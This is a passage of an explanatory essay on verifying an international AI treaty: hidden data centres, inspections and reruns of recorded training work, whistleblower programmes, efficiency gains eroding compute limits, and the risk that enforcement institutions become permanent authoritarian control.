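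A determined government could also try to hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater data centre could in principle hold 100,000 chips, but that repairing them during a long training run would be extremely hard. A converted mine would be easier to maintain. An underwater site would be easiest to spot by satellite during construction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips because hidden data centres are so difficult to find. Companies and researchers already count chips and photograph sites, but an international register is still only a proposal.

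### Inspecting sites and checking what the chips do

Inspectors who entered a building would recognise a data centre from its racks and cooling equipment. They could count the chips, seal doors and install cameras, but they could not tell by looking whether a chip was being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Nuclear and chemical inspectors do similar work, so the basic methods exist. The closest equivalent in AI is the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they work there by invitation.

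To check what the chips do, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest several methods that could back each other up. One of them would work roughly like this:

1. The operator records every large job, including the code, the data and saved copies of the model.
2. Inspectors rerun pieces of the recorded work on a small set of computers that both sides trust, and compare the results.
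3. Power meters or other sensors show roughly how much work the whole site has done.
4. Inspectors compare that total with the records. If the site has done much more work than the records explain, someone may be hiding a job.

If 5% of the recorded pieces were false and a rerun always exposed a false one, checking 60 pieces at random would catch the operator about 95% of the time. An operator might instead invent data that produces the right results when rerun, and nobody has a reliable defence against that yet. Reruns of honest work can also differ slightly from the record, so an operator who cheated could blame a mismatch on normal variation.

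Other methods would use security features inside the chips, or devices that read the data passing between them. Inspectors could also connect the chips with slow cables, which would hinder training but still let finished models run, because training with current methods needs much faster connections. Some chip security features are already common, but Baker and colleagues think states could get around most of these technical checks until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions of the chip features to take another two to five years. Until then, inspectors could require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors can't check. That would be reliable, but it would also prevent permitted uses of those chips.

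All these checks could reveal military secrets or help someone steal a model. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms control between verifying compliance and protecting security. Baker and colleagues want tools that confirm an operator's claim without showing inspectors the model or the data, but engineers still have to build and test many of them.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal things that no sensor would detect, such as a secret laboratory or a plan to cheat next year. The draft treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview each other's researchers and track where those researchers work. It would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Such programmes need no new technology, so governments could start them quickly.

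Their success would depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal or frightened those people are. If 200 people knew and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, it would be 18%. Even 1% may be optimistic, given how long the huge Soviet germ weapons programme stayed secret. The draft also lets a researcher's own government oversee the interviews, which could easily keep a frightened witness quiet.

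### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, the length of Finke's first phase, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today. After a little over four years, a training run that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take only 10²², so it would no longer need approval, and 16 H100s could finish it in about a week.

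Progress can also come in jumps. The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the computing needed about sevenfold on its own. The treaty's technical body could keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to monitor more and more machines, eventually including home computers.

This is why the draft also restricts research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips, but allows narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But developing a useful idea might take only a few people and ordinary computers, so a research ban would probably slow progress a good deal without stopping it.

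The draft also looks weaker now than when it was written. It concentrates on the training of new models, on the assumption that existing ones could do little to speed up AI research. If Amodei is right that this has changed, a treaty would also have to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues say is much harder to check.

### Less demanding agreements

Governments could begin with something more modest, or put the most advanced work into a single project.

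| Design | What members would do | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident sharing | Warn each other of accidents and large training runs | Sets no limit on what anyone builds |
| Common testing standards | Test models for the same dangers before wide release | A model can be dangerous before its release, and tests can miss things |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Declare large data centres and admit inspectors | Needs agreed limits and cannot easily find hidden sites |
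| Joint development | Build the most advanced AI together | Everyone else still has to stay within limits |

Incident sharing requires the least of its members. Testing standards need more checking than they might seem to, because inspectors must confirm that a company released the same model it tested. An AI agency would face a harder problem than the IAEA does, because nuclear inspectors know roughly how much plutonium is needed for a bomb, while nobody knows how much computing it would take to produce an uncontrollable AI.

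A joint project would remove much of the pressure to race, and its members could decide together how much to spend on safety. The idea resembles the 1946 American plan for international ownership of nuclear plants. Finke warns that the project would require cooperation that may be unprecedented, and that it could become powerful relative to any single member. If the limits could end only once a particular country had joined, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

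### The danger of permanent control

Any institution strong enough to stop everyone from building a technology could also become very hard to remove. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explored how much control survival might require. He compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. If only one person in 100 million wanted to destroy a city, a world of 8 billion would contain 80 such people.

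Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives, including destructive ones. He imagined one way the world might leave it, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones while AI monitors the recordings and alerts officers. He did not claim the hypothesis was true, and he warned that building such a system would be dangerous even if nobody intended to misuse it.

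The hypothesis is hard to test because it concerns inventions that nobody has made. Technology can also help defenders. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for speeding up defensive technology, such as protection against pandemics and hackers, without concentrating power. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper than defending against them, in which case Buterin's approach would help but not be enough.

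The most serious objection is that global cooperation could itself lead to an existential catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that past totalitarian states softened partly because their leaders died and freer countries offered a visible alternative. A world government would have no such rivals, and better surveillance could help it survive a change of leader. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) notes that both dictatorships and democracies already use AI for surveillance.

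The draft treaty would involve far less surveillance than Bostrom's tags, since it would monitor large groups of chips and some researchers but almost no one else. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research now partly to avoid monitoring home computers later, which they consider morally undesirable. They also argue that the present course is more dangerous than the treaty, because a private company that controlled a superintelligence might put perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made.

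That is a good argument if superintelligence is close and the treaty would stop it, but it doesn't make the treaty's institutions safe. The United States and China could amend the treaty without the other members' consent, and those members could leave only by giving up their large groups of chips. The two powers would check each other as long as they remained rivals, but little in the text would protect anyone else if they became partners. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists how to avoid authoritarianism as an open question.

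Several safeguards could reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, openness and control by several countries. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring only very large amounts of computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Bostrom suggested a system that works only with the permission of several independent groups and gives each official only the information the job requires. The draft could also give other members a vote on amendments.

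An end date would help too, because the two powers would have to win consent again to keep the controls in place. But a country that wanted to race could wait for the controls to expire. If safety research had made little progress by then, members would have to either let the race resume or extend controls they had meant to be temporary.
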